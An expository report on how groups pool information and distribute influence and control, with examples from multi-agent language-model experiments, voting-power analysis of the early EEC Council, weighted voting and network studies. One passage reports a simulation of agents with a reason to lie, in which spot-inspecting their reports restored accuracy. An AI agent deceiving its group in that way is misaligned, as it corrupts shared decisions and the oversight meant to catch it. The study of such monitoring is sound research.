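In one task, the agents had to find the right answer among 12 possibilities using 16 clue cards. Each card ruled out one or more possibilities, for example by stating that the answer was neither K nor E. Each worker agent copied its own cards into a standard form. Under the rules, each copy was checked against the original card, and valid copies went into a common table. A final agent used the table to choose an answer.

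| Workers and cards | Share of decisive clues in the table | Tables that settled the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers with 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers with 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers with 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the right rules, a model with 8 billion parameters answered correctly 58 percentage points more often than a model with 70 billion parameters that reasoned without them, using the same number of model calls. A better reasoner can do more with the clues it has, but it can't deduce the contents of cards it never receives.

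The final agent did all the deduction. Each worker only had to copy its cards correctly, like a pelorus operator reading off three digits, and did not need to understand the puzzle or even know that there was one.

The clue cards are easier than a true hidden profile because a worker's own cards are insufficient but don't point to a wrong answer. The checking also makes the task easier, because rules that can compare every copy with the original card have access to all the evidence, which a hiring committee's chair doesn't have. The experiment shows how much pooling matters once somebody has arranged it, but it doesn't show that agents left to talk would pool evidence themselves. On MoltBook, where Li and colleagues asked agents to combine facts from several comments, most of the posts got no outside reply.

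Rules also helped when the shared information was wrong. In one of Han's tasks, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting, repeated attempts and debate all preserved the error, because reports that share a source aren't independent. Checking each claim against the records put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one. When Han added one false but properly formatted report to a discussion, rules that checked it against the evidence led to scores 50 points higher than rules that checked only the format.

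Han also simulated agents that had a reason to lie. Inspecting 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was better than making the agents' own information more reliable. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a report was false, even the harshest penalty had no effect. We don't know whether these results apply to real language models, because the two model families he tested told the truth in all 2,400 decisions.

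A better reasoner is the right remedy when the information is available but needs interpreting. Han gave three more capable models the raw records in tasks about outdated information, expertise and unreliable reports. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a great deal from the rules and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited somewhat, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, apparently because it could interpret the records without them. Each comparison used only ten pairs of trials, so the exact differences between models are uncertain.

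Sometimes neither remedy addresses the problem. Given the same evidence, agents scored about 7 points higher when they read the passages in order than when they received a structured summary of how the passages were connected. The summary left nothing out but was harder to use.

### Knowing whom to ask

A group can pool its facts without a secretary if its members know who is likely to know which facts. Psychologists call this division of knowledge *transactive memory*. Han cites human studies in which groups coordinated better when their members knew who had access to what expertise. The radio assemblers who had trained together are an example.

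Han built an artificial version in which public credentials showed which agent had evidence on which subject. The credentials were useful because they were accurate, so he compared this version with one that used the same procedure but misleading credentials. An agent can send another agent the right question without understanding its subject, but it must be right about who the expert is.

Members may also need a similar picture of the task and of one another's roles, which psychologists call a *shared mental model*. A brake specialist who knows that the alignment specialist must see the car next has part of such a model, even if she knows nothing about alignment. This shared understanding of how the work fits together contributes to success, but a team could have it without any member understanding the whole car.

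A shared picture also has to stay up to date. In one of Han's tasks, later records replaced earlier ones, and the rules kept a current summary for everyone. Scores were higher than with a degraded version of the same rules, by 15 points for two of the models and 30 for a third, but only the 30-point gain was clearly more than chance.

### What happens when the task changes

People improved the wheel without understanding it, while groups given hidden profiles failed even though they had all the necessary facts between them. The difference is in what the tasks require. To improve a wheel, people need to see which version is faster and keep it. Choosing the right candidate requires somebody to receive facts that are spread among several people. Repairing a car that needs two specialists also takes coordination. None of these tasks requires every participant to understand the whole, though each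 becomes easier if some participants understand the relevant part.

Understanding matters more when people have to do something new and can't try things until one works. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) imagine someone showing a novice how to gut a fish through a small hole in its neck. A novice who only copies may not know which other fish this works for. A rule such as "do this with all flatfish" helps until the novice catches a fish it doesn't cover. Someone who knows why the hole goes in the neck can make a sensible guess about an unfamiliar fish. O'Madagain and Tomasello think human culture began to change much faster when people also shared their reasons for doing things, and chose methods because the reasons were convincing.

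In one version of Saral and colleagues' wheel, the aim was speed, and the best positions for the top, right, bottom and left weights were 5, 3, 1 and 1. In the other, the aim was slowness, the right-hand weight was heavier, and the best positions were 11, 6, 12 and 8. Someone who had only inherited the first arrangement would have little idea how to find the second, but someone who understood inertia would know at once to move the weights outwards.

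This suggests that asking for a slow wheel would test understanding better than asking for another fast one. Suppose we estimate a 0.2 chance that the last person in a chain understands the wheel. If she would end up with a fast wheel 90% of the time with understanding and 80% of the time without it, her success raises that chance only to about 0.22. We then ask her for a slow wheel and give her one attempt. If she would succeed 70% of the time with understanding and 10% of the time without it, success raises the chance to about 0.66. The figures are illustrative, but they show how people who seemed equally competent can differ a great deal once the task changes. To learn whether everyone in the chain understood the wheel, we would have to give each of them the new task alone.

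## Taking part, having influence and having control

Questioning people individually can show what each understands, but not how much power they have. The person who understands a decision best may have no vote on it. People can also do essential work for a group without having any say in what it does, as the junior sailors on the *Palau* do.

Suppose the tenants of an old block of flats elect a committee of five to get the roof repaired. People can matter to the outcome in quite different ways:

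- *Contributing to the result.* Petra collects the builders' quotes and copies them for everyone. The committee needs the copies, but it would choose the same builder whoever had made them.
- *Changing the result.* Omar notices that the cheapest quote leaves out the scaffolding, and two members change their minds.
- *Deciding the result.* The other four are split two against two, so Ruth's vote settles the matter.
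- *Setting the agenda.* Before anybody met, Simon chose which three builders to ask for quotes.
- *Changing the rules or the membership.* The landlord can dissolve the committee, or announce that any repair over £10,000 needs her approval.

Omar and Ruth have influence, while Simon and the landlord have control. The landlord may never attend a meeting or read a quote, but she still has more control than anyone on the committee. So even if everybody took part, power could have been distributed in almost any way.

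### Getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known definition of power, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman who makes drivers turn off a road they would normally follow does have power over them.

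The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A doesn't act)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at 0.01, M is 0 and the request gives Dahl no power over Jones. If threatening to fail Jones unless he reads the book raises the chance to 0.99, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn and the boy always responds by going swimming.

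Dahl adds that A's action must come before B's response and have some connection to it. One of his examples shows why the order of events matters. The top officials of a company immediately carry out every policy its president announces, but the head of the sales department has suggested each policy to the president beforehand. Someone who looked only at who gives the orders would overestimate the president's power.

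In this article Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, though he accepts that other purposes require distinctions between them. In this report's terms, his formula measures A's influence on one response. We can also apply it to control by choosing a response such as "the committee changes its rules".

Comparing two people's power is harder. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thinks any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary, because no single scale can validly combine the number of people affected, what they do and how much their behaviour changes.

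### What never comes to a vote

In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that researchers who study only decisions miss a second "face" of power, the ability to keep an issue from being decided at all. Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, credits them and E. E. Schattschneider with drawing political scientists' attention to this ability. Schattschneider thought the most fundamental political conflict was over what to fight about.

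Members of the roof committee might vote freely and equally on every builder, while the chair prevents any discussion of whether the landlord should pay. That question never comes to a vote, so the minutes contain no sign that anyone exercised power over it.

A chair who can't keep anything off the agenda may still control the order of business. Suppose three people have to choose between the builders Ash, Birch and Clay:

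| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Ash | Birch | Clay |
| Member 2 | Birch | Clay | Ash |
| Member 3 | Clay | Ash | Birch |

Two out of three prefer Ash to Birch, two prefer Birch to Clay, and two prefer Clay to Ash. The members vote on two of the builders and then compare the winner with the third. If Birch meets Clay first, Birch wins and then loses to Ash. If Ash meets Clay first, Clay wins and then loses to Birch. The builder left until last always wins, as long as everybody votes for the one they prefer. Whoever chooses the order therefore chooses the builder, although each member has exactly one vote. (In the discursive dilemma, the choice between voting on the reasons and voting on the conclusion gives a chair a similar opportunity.)

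The sociologist Steven Lukes argued in the 1970s that both accounts look for conflict, whether open or kept off the agenda, and so miss the power A can have over B by shaping what B wants. Suppose the landlord has told the tenants for years, in a newsletter, that all old roofs leak and only troublemakers complain. The tenants don't ask for repairs. Anyone could put the roof on the agenda, but the tenants would vote unanimously to leave it alone.

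This kind of power is clearly possible but hard to establish. The tenants may really not mind the leak, and an investigator who assumes that contented people have been misled could claim to find hidden power wherever people are content. To apply Dahl's formula, we would need to estimate what the tenants would want without the newsletter, perhaps by asking people in a similar building who never received it. If those people were equally content, we would have little reason to think the landlord had shaped anyone's wishes.

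### How often a vote decides

The influence of a vote is easier to measure, because the voting rule determines the outcome for every possible combination of votes. The usual measure is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who wrote about it in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, point out that the British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same idea in 1946 and that almost everyone had forgotten it.

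A participant's vote is decisive if the motion passes when they vote yes and fails when they vote no. The *Banzhaf measure* of their power is the share of all possible combinations of the others' yes or no votes in which their own vote is decisive. In a committee of three that decides by majority, with one vote each, the other two members can vote in four ways. A member's vote is decisive in the two where the others disagree, so each member's measure is 2/4, or 1/2.

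Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, apply the measure to the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972 the Council had six members. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Under the main voting rule, a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

For each country, the other five could vote in 32 ways:

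| Country | Votes | Proposal passes if it votes yes | Proposal passes if it votes no | Its vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 12 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 10 of 32 = 5/16 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 10 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 6 of 32 = 3/16 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 7 of 32 | 7 of 32 | 0 |

Luxembourg's single vote could decide a result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes. But the other countries had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, and even numbers can't add up to 11. Luxembourg could attend every meeting and vote on every proposal under this rule without ever changing a result.

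The last column is Dahl's M, calculated on the assumption that all combinations of the other countries' votes are equally likely. It also shows that we can't infer a country's influence from its number of votes alone. France had twice as many votes as Belgium but only 5/3 as much influence. Votes and influence are sometimes closer to proportional. Felsenthal and Machover mention Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would have disproportionate power in the House of Representatives if each state voted as a bloc. He was right that power can be disproportionate to votes, but with the vote numbers he was worried about, the two would have been almost exactly proportional.

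Nor can we judge influence by how often people get their way. If every country tossed a coin, Luxembourg would be on the winning side half the time by luck alone. France would be on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible votes. Penrose removed the luck by doubling the success rate and subtracting one:

Luxembourg: 2 × 32/64 − 1 = 0

France: 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16

These are the same figures as before. A committee member who was on the winning side of every vote may have had a lot of influence, or may just have gone along with the majority.

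### Luxembourg's other powers

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that this account, where textbooks often stop, gives a misleading picture of the country's position. The rule requiring only 12 votes applied when the Council had to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. In other cases decided by weighted voting, at least four countries also had to be in favour. Luxembourg's vote then decided the outcome in one of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote, when the three large countries voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no. Every country also had a veto during a transitional period that lasted until the end of 1965.

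Luxembourg also worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. Suppose the three had agreed to cast all five of their votes together, following the majority among them. Each would then have decided the Council's result in 3/16 of cases. Belgium and the Netherlands would have kept the influence they had before, Luxembourg's would have risen from zero, and each large country's would have risen from 5/16 to 6/16. One country can gain influence in this sense without another losing any, because the total isn't fixed.

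Luxembourg had much more control than influence. The 1957 *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* allowed a new country to join only if the Council agreed unanimously and every existing member ratified the terms. Changes to the treaty also needed ratification by every member, so Luxembourg could veto any change to the voting rule, even though that rule gave it no influence.

The Commission had no vote in the Council, but it had considerable power over the agenda. When the Council had to act on a Commission proposal, it could amend the proposal only by a unanimous vote. Suppose the Commission proposed a tariff of 10%, and five of the six countries preferred 8%. If the sixth refused to amend the proposal, the five could accept 10% or reject it, but they couldn't adopt 8% unless the Commission changed its proposal.

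Individual politicians also mattered. After France boycotted the Council in 1965, Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, helped to end the crisis while presiding over the Council. He proposed a compromise that gave every country an informal veto when its vital interests were at stake. Luxembourg had the weakest vote in the Council, so nobody could have predicted from the votes alone that it would help to change how the other countries' votes worked.

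### What the Banzhaf measure leaves out

Voting power calculations treat each country's vote as a coin toss, which is not how real countries vote. Albert criticised this kind of calculation as "measurement without theory". *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* replies that mathematicians measure things too, as Archimedes did in his work on the circle.

This is a fair answer if the question is about the voting rule. The Banzhaf measure describes the opportunities that a rule gives each voter before we know anything about their opinions. It doesn't predict who will influence a decision. In a committee of three where two members always vote the same way, the rule gives each member a measure of 1/2, but the third member's vote is never decisive. We can conclude more from a measure of zero, because no pattern of opinions could have made Luxembourg's vote decisive under the 12-vote rule.

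The measure can also understate the strength of a veto. If all six countries had to agree, each country's vote would decide the outcome in only 1 of 32 cases, the one in which the other five all vote yes. Under a simple majority of four countries out of six, each would decide in 10 of 32. Yet unanimity lets any country block a proposal alone, which none can do under a simple majority. Both rules divide power equally among the countries, but under unanimity they have an equal ability to obstruct and very little ability to get anything done.

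Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a rival index in 1954 that doesn't reflect this difference. It gives every country 1/6 under either rule because it measures only relative power. Felsenthal and Machover explain that Shapley and Shubik thought of power as a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. This suits parties bargaining over cabinet seats, but it suits the roof committee less well, because a sound roof also benefits those who lost the vote.

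### When unequal votes give better answers

A group can make reliably good decisions without giving all its members an equal say. The most accurate way of voting can even require unequal power.

Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions independently. Two experts are each right with probability 0.9, and the other three with probability 0.6. The chance that both experts are right is 0.81, the chance that exactly one is right is 0.18, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.01. With one vote each, the majority is right if at least one, two or three of the other voters, respectively, are also right:

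0.81 × 0.936 + 0.18 × 0.648 + 0.01 × 0.216 ≈ 0.877

Now give each expert three votes and the others one each, so that a majority is five votes out of nine. If the experts agree, their six votes win. If they disagree, they cancel each other out and the majority of the other three decides:

0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 ≈ 0.927

| | Majority is right | Each expert decides | Each other voter decides |
|---|---|---|---|
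| One vote each | 87.7% | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 92.7% | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With equal votes, the group does worse than either expert alone. With weighted votes, it does better than either expert, partly because the three weaker voters settle disagreements between the experts. Each expert has three times as many votes as each weaker voter but only twice the influence. Giving the experts nine votes each instead of three would make no difference, because the same combinations of people would still win.

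No other rule would do better with these five people, provided that yes and no start out equally likely to be right and that each person is as reliable when the right answer is yes as when it is no. Each expert's vote then multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each other vote multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Two experts who agree multiply the odds of their answer by 81, while three opposing votes from the others multiply the odds of the other answer by only about 3.4, so letting the three overrule the two would be a mistake.

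If all five people were equally reliable, their votes would be equally strong evidence, so it would be best to weight them equally. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) covers this case. Suppose an odd number of people, three or more, vote independently, and each has the same chance of being right, greater than one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person's chance is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

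Condorcet's theorem therefore supports equal votes as a way to reach the right answer only when the voters are equally reliable. There may be other reasons for equal votes. For example, the tenants might think they should all have the same say about their own roof even if two of them are builders.

A group whose members have equal power can reach the same accuracy. If five people are each right 78% of the time and have one vote each, the group is right about 92.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the experts and their colleagues with weighted votes. An outsider who saw only the two groups' answers would find it very hard to tell which group had equal votes.

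### When the voters aren't independent, or the experts aren't experts

The calculation assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently and that we know who the experts are. The results change when either assumption fails:

| What happens | Equal votes | Votes of 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| The two experts always give the same answer | 86.4% | 90.0% |
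| The three other voters always give the same answer | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| We give one expert's extra votes to a weaker voter by mistake | 87.7% | 87.3% |
| We give both experts' extra votes to weaker voters by mistake | 87.7% | 80.1% |

If the experts have read the same textbook and always agree, they control six of the nine votes, and the other three voters have no more influence than Luxembourg had. If instead the experts sometimes disagree and the other three copy one another, those three decide the result whenever the experts split evenly, but together they are no more reliable than one person who is right 60% of the time. Likewise, if 100 people copy one person's answer, all 101 are right only as often as that person is.

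Mistaking one weaker voter for an expert eliminates the whole benefit of weighting, and this mistake is easy to make. If we treat anyone who got at least nine of ten earlier questions right as an expert, there is a 13% chance that at least one of the three weaker voters will qualify.

Whoever assigns the weights has control over the group, even without a vote. If the five set the weights themselves under the existing rule, two experts who agree can outvote the others and keep their extra votes even after their judgement has declined. A group that wants accurate answers therefore has a reason to let someone else review the weights from time to time.

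Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence in practice either. The 3/8 in the table describes only the voting rule, because it assumes that everybody votes at random. If the five vote as reliably as described, then under equal votes each expert decides about 30% of the time and each other voter about 22%. With weighted votes, the figures are about 38% and 9%.

### Does research on distributed cognition leave power out?

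Critics of research on distributed cognition say that it describes how information moves through a group but neglects who has power over whom. For example, a diagram of the *Palau*'s fix cycle could include every bearing and phone line without showing that some people on the phone can give orders to the others.

This is unfair as a description of Hutchins's work. Giere points out that the ship's social structure, and even the culture of the US Navy, are central to Hutchins's analysis, and concludes that the social system is part of the cognitive system. He says the same about the cyclotron laboratory he observed in the 1980s. The people monitoring the incoming data were most likely professors who had helped to design the experiment. Full-time employees might look after the detectors, and technicians without doctorates probably kept the accelerator in tune. Giere thinks we can't adequately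 understand how the laboratory works without understanding these differences in role and status.

Still, the critics have a point. Giere mentions rank because it helps explain how the system produces its results. That is a different question from who benefits from the arrangement, whether the people at the bottom could refuse it, and who could change it. A researcher could describe every order given during a fix without asking why one person is entitled to give orders.

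Information flow alone can't answer such questions. For example, two newspapers might each have an editor who chooses which of the reporters' stories to print. At one, the reporters elect the editor and can vote her out. At the other, the owner appoints the editor, who can dismiss the reporters. On an ordinary day, the same messages could pass between the same people in both newsrooms, and the papers might be equally good, even though control is distributed very differently. To find that difference, a researcher would have to read the contracts or be there when the reporters and the editor disagree about something important.

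### What it would take to show equal power

Someone who claims that the members of a group have equal power has to show more than that they all take part. The evidence should cover influence over results and control over the arrangement itself:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| If we change one participant's input, how often does the result change? | Trials that change one person's input and keep the others' the same |
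| Who can veto a decision? | The rules, and cases where one person objected and the rest wanted to go ahead |
| Who decides what comes up, and in what order? | Early drafts, rejected proposals and complaints that never reached a meeting |
| Who can exclude a member? | Records of who appointed and dismissed people |
| Who can leave, and at what cost? | What happened to people who left, and to the group without them |
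| Who can alter the rules? | The procedure for changing them, and who has managed to use it |

A member whose opinion matches the final decision may have followed the group instead of leading it, so a match alone doesn't show influence. To compare members' influence, researchers could give one member of the roof committee a different quote from the one the others receive, see whether the committee chooses a different builder, and repeat this with each member. If the choice changes much more often when Omar gets the different quote than when Petra does, Omar has more influence over that kind of decision, even if they speak for equally long.

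A trial on one kind of decision doesn't show that people have equal power over other kinds. Omar might have most of the influence over builders and none over the budget. Dahl's example of the students and the police also suggests that we shouldn't expect to be able to add up influence over different kinds of decision. If Omar has more influence over decisions and Simon has more control over the agenda, there may be no sensible answer to whether these differences balance out. A claim that power is equal overall is safest when people are roughly equal in each respect that matters.

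The possibility of leaving is easy to overlook because it isn't in the voting rules. Suppose Ruth could easily move to another building and is the only tenant who knows a good builder. The others may give way whenever she threatens to go. Petra has the same vote and the same right to leave, but her threat would change nothing, because she can't afford to live anywhere else and nobody would miss her copies.

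Vetoes are hard to observe because people anticipate them. If the committee drops a plan for solar panels because everyone expects the landlord to refuse, there is no refusal to record. Dahl's condition that the action must come before the response is hard to apply here, since the landlord hasn't done anything about the panels, though she may have earned her reputation for refusing years ago. A researcher who found no vetoes in the minutes might conclude that nobody had the power to veto. It would be better to ask the members what they considered proposing and why they dropped it, and then see what they propose under a different landlord.

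## Whether capable groups share influence equally

Few researchers have examined influence, vetoes, agendas and the freedom to leave in the same group. Most have compared how well groups perform with something simpler, such as who talks, which is about the easiest thing to record.

### Even conversations and good scores

The best-known link between equality and capability comes from Woolley and colleagues, who found that groups with more even turn-taking tended to have higher collective intelligence, the general factor behind a group's scores on many tasks. Some of their groups wore electronic badges, which MIT News says kept a complete record of conversational patterns. The researchers counted each member's speaking turns, and the variation in these counts within a group had a correlation of −0.41 with collective intelligence.

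A correlation of this size leaves plenty of exceptions. Differences in turn-taking were associated with about 17% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 37% of the groups with more uneven conversations than average would still score above average. Sharing the conversation evenly may help a group, but many groups do well without it.

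It is also unclear whether equal turn-taking caused the better scores. Woolley and colleagues found that collective intelligence was also predicted by how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. When they put turn-taking, the eye test and the proportion of women into one analysis, all three had similar predictive power, but only the eye test reached statistical significance. People who read emotions well may both let others speak and cooperate better in other ways. Or success may make turn-taking more equal, since everyone has something to say when a group is making progress. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign groups to different rules about speaking.

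Later results are mixed. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, found the same tendency in groups of four, whether they sat round a table or could only type to one another. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found no significant link among students at an Australian university.

| Study | Groups | What varied between members | Correlation with the group's score |
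|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | Some of 192 | Number of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Engel and colleagues, face to face | 32 | Time spent speaking | −0.30 |
| Engel and colleagues, online | 36 | Words typed in chat | −0.41 |
| Rowe and colleagues | 29 | Number of speaking turns | 0.19 |

With only 32 groups, a correlation of −0.30 could easily be due to chance (two-sided p ≈ 0.10). Engel and colleagues also found that evenness explained little after they accounted for the eye test and the group's total amount of communication. Rowe and colleagues' result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.52, which includes zero but excludes −0.41.

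The disagreement may be partly due to the measure, the standard deviation of members' speaking turns. If three people take 10, 20 and 30 turns, the standard deviation is 10. If they talk for twice as long in the same proportions, it rises to 20, though the conversation is no less even. Talkative groups therefore look more unequal than they are. They also did better in Engel and colleagues' study, so this flaw could hide a real benefit of even conversation. Comparing each member's share of the turns would avoid the problem.

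Carnegie Mellon University (2021) reports that, in the studies Riedl and colleagues pooled, how members worked together was about twice as important as individual skill in predicting collective intelligence. Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, describes the relevant processes as the group's effort, its strategy, and how well members' contributions match their skills. A group does well on the last of these if its best mathematician does most of the mathematics, so part of what predicts success is a kind of inequality in how much members contribute to a task.

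Rowe and colleagues add that the pooled studies all used the same online set of tests, and that most of the published studies left out of the pooled analysis reached different conclusions. *g versus c* reports that independent attempts to reproduce the general factor itself failed, partly or completely. The link between a group's capability and evenly shared conversation is therefore suggestive at best.

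### Equal turns and unequal influence

Counting turns measures participation, but we can learn about influence only by finding out what other people do after someone speaks. On the roof committee, Omar changed two votes with one remark about scaffolding, while Petra could read quotes aloud all evening without changing any.

Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, kept the two apart in a computer simulation. Three simulated people estimate some quantity. In each round one of them, picked at random, states a current estimate, and the other two move towards it:

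new estimate = old estimate + w × (speaker's estimate − old estimate)

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and measures how much that listener trusts that speaker. Suppose a listener's estimate is −0.8, the speaker says 0.3, and w is 0.3. The listener moves to −0.8 + 0.3 × 1.1 = −0.47. With a weight of 0, the listener wouldn't move at all, however often that person spoke.

Everyone had the same chance of speaking in each round. First estimates had a standard deviation around the truth of 1 for good performers and 5 for bad performers. The researchers looked for the weights that made the group most accurate. A group of three has six weights, and trying six values for each gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. The researchers ran 5,000 discussions with each combination and averaged the 30 best.

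| Group | Best weights |
|---|---|
| Three good performers | Everyone gives the others about 0.2 |
| Two good, one bad | The good performers give each other about 0.2 and ignore the bad one, who gives each of them about 0.7 |
| One good, two bad | The bad performers give the good one 0.9 and each other 0.5; the good one ignores both |
| Three bad performers | Everyone gives the others about 0.2 |

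Groups did best with equal influence when their members were equally skilled. When skills differed, a group did best if a member who spoke as often as the others had no influence on the good performers.

Moussaïd and colleagues compared discussion with simply averaging the three first estimates. Averaging was more accurate when everyone had the same skill. In mixed groups, discussion eventually won, because members learned whom to follow. We can see why from the typical error (the standard deviation) of different ways to combine the first estimates, assuming that people's errors are independent:

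| Group | Average of all three | Good performers only | Best possible weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three good | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Two good, one bad | 1.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| One good, two bad | 2.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the mixed groups, averaging everyone equally does worse than relying on one good performer alone. The best weighting gives a bad performer 1/25 of a good performer's weight, which is barely better than leaving the bad performer out.

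After each of 100 discussions, the simulated people gave more weight to anyone who had been clearly more accurate than themselves, and less to everyone else. They tended to overrate one another because they judged each person by the first estimate they heard from them. Someone who speaks late has already improved their estimate by listening to the others, so they look more skilled than they are. Groups did best when members corrected for this by somewhat discounting one another's performance. Late speakers gained influence in the long run, while early speakers had more effect on the current discussion. Two equally skilled people who speak equally often can therefore differ in influence because of when they speak.

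This study specifies influence exactly, but it has no human participants, and nobody in it controls the rules. It also weights people rather than their arguments, so a brilliant argument from a distrusted speaker has no special effect. In real discussions, the argument itself often changes people's minds. Moussaïd and colleagues did not test unequal speaking turns, so their results don't contradict Woolley's. They suggest that socially sensitive people may be better at noticing who is skilled, which would help explain why such people form better groups.

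### Putting one person at the centre

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people to make numerical estimates, which they could revise after seeing other people's. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised one or a control group. Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017) reports that more than 1,300 people took part, in networks of 40, and that the centralised networks had one leader with ties to everyone else.

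In the decentralised networks, the average estimate became more accurate as people saw one another's answers. In the centralised networks, the person in the middle dominated, and the group's estimate was more likely to become less accurate. That person was placed there at random, so there was no reason to expect them to be a good judge.

People in the decentralised networks were equally connected but not equally influential, which is why their estimates improved. Those with more accurate estimates tended to revise them less, and this gave them more influence over the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 100, 130 and 160, an average of 130. Each then sees the average of the other two. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the estimates become 122.5, 130 and 137.5, and their average is still 130. If the accurate person stays at 100 and the others move halfway, the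 average falls to 122.5, which is closer to the truth.

This improvement isn't guaranteed. In financial forecasting, groups with equal connections have settled on their initial average, although individual members got closer to the truth. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that the result depends on people's initial estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people say 60, 70, 80, 90 and 300. The average is 120, and giving some extra influence to any of the four lowest would pull it down toward the truth. With other initial estimates, giving extra influence to most members would pull the average away from the truth.

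Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of the crowd. That applies to estimates, where errors can cancel out. A centre is useful when a group needs to gather scattered facts. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* notes that centralisation all but guarantees that somebody in the middle has access to all the critical information, but that this person can also be a bottleneck and the group's judgement can suffer. A hiring committee might therefore want one secretary to collect everyone's facts but not to choose the candidate.

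### Leaders that nobody recognises

A few members can have most of the influence even in a group without a centre. In 2005 Iain Couzin and colleagues published simulations of moving groups such as shoals and herds. Each simulated animal avoided collisions, and otherwise stayed near its neighbours and lined up with them. A few also had a preferred direction, as if they knew where the food was. The others had no preference and couldn't tell which animals were informed.

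A few informed animals could steer the whole group because they leaned towards their preferred direction and their neighbours followed. Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed animals. Couzin and colleagues measured this influence by comparing where the group went with where the informed animals wanted to go. The idea of control hardly applies, because no animal could give orders, exclude others or change the rules by which the group moved.

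Animals with no information about where to go can also change the group's choice. In experiments published in 2011, Couzin and colleagues trained a majority of golden shiners to swim to one coloured target and a minority to swim to another, whose colour the fish naturally preferred. The group often followed the minority, whose preference was stronger. When the researchers added untrained fish, the group followed the majority more often. The untrained fish tended to go in whichever direction more of their neighbours took, so the size of each side mattered more than the strength of its preference.

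An animal's position in its group's social network can matter as much to its influence as its knowledge does. Sueur, Deneubourg and Petit (2012), in *From Social Network (Centralized vs. Decentralized) to Collective Decision-Making*, simulated groups whose networks ranged from star-shaped, in which one animal has ties to all the others, to completely even. As the network became more even, the central animal lost its lead in deciding when the group moved. That lead came from the animal's ties to others rather than from better information about where to go.

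### Who runs a wiki

Almost anyone can change a page on a wiki, a website that volunteers write and edit together, so wikis seem a good place to find equal power. In 2014 Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill used data from 683 wikis to test whether power is equal there. They drew on the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that even democratic organisations come under the rule of a few as they grow.

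Shaw and Hill found support for Michels. As wikis gained contributors, they appointed new administrators less often, and existing administrators became more dominant in running the project and undid more of other people's contributions. Administrators can typically delete pages and block users, so the researchers were measuring something close to control. A newcomer might write half the articles and still have no say over who becomes an administrator.

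Successful wikis can clearly have very unequal control, but we can't conclude that they succeeded because of it. Shaw and Hill studied growth in the number of contributors, not the quality of the articles. Growth might concentrate control because large projects need more policing, or because early administrators protect their position. If administrators were protecting their position, the wiki might have done better with more administrators.

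### Influence among artificial agents and people

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published a direct test in which groups of 24 to 200 agents based on language models played a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a shared name without a leader.

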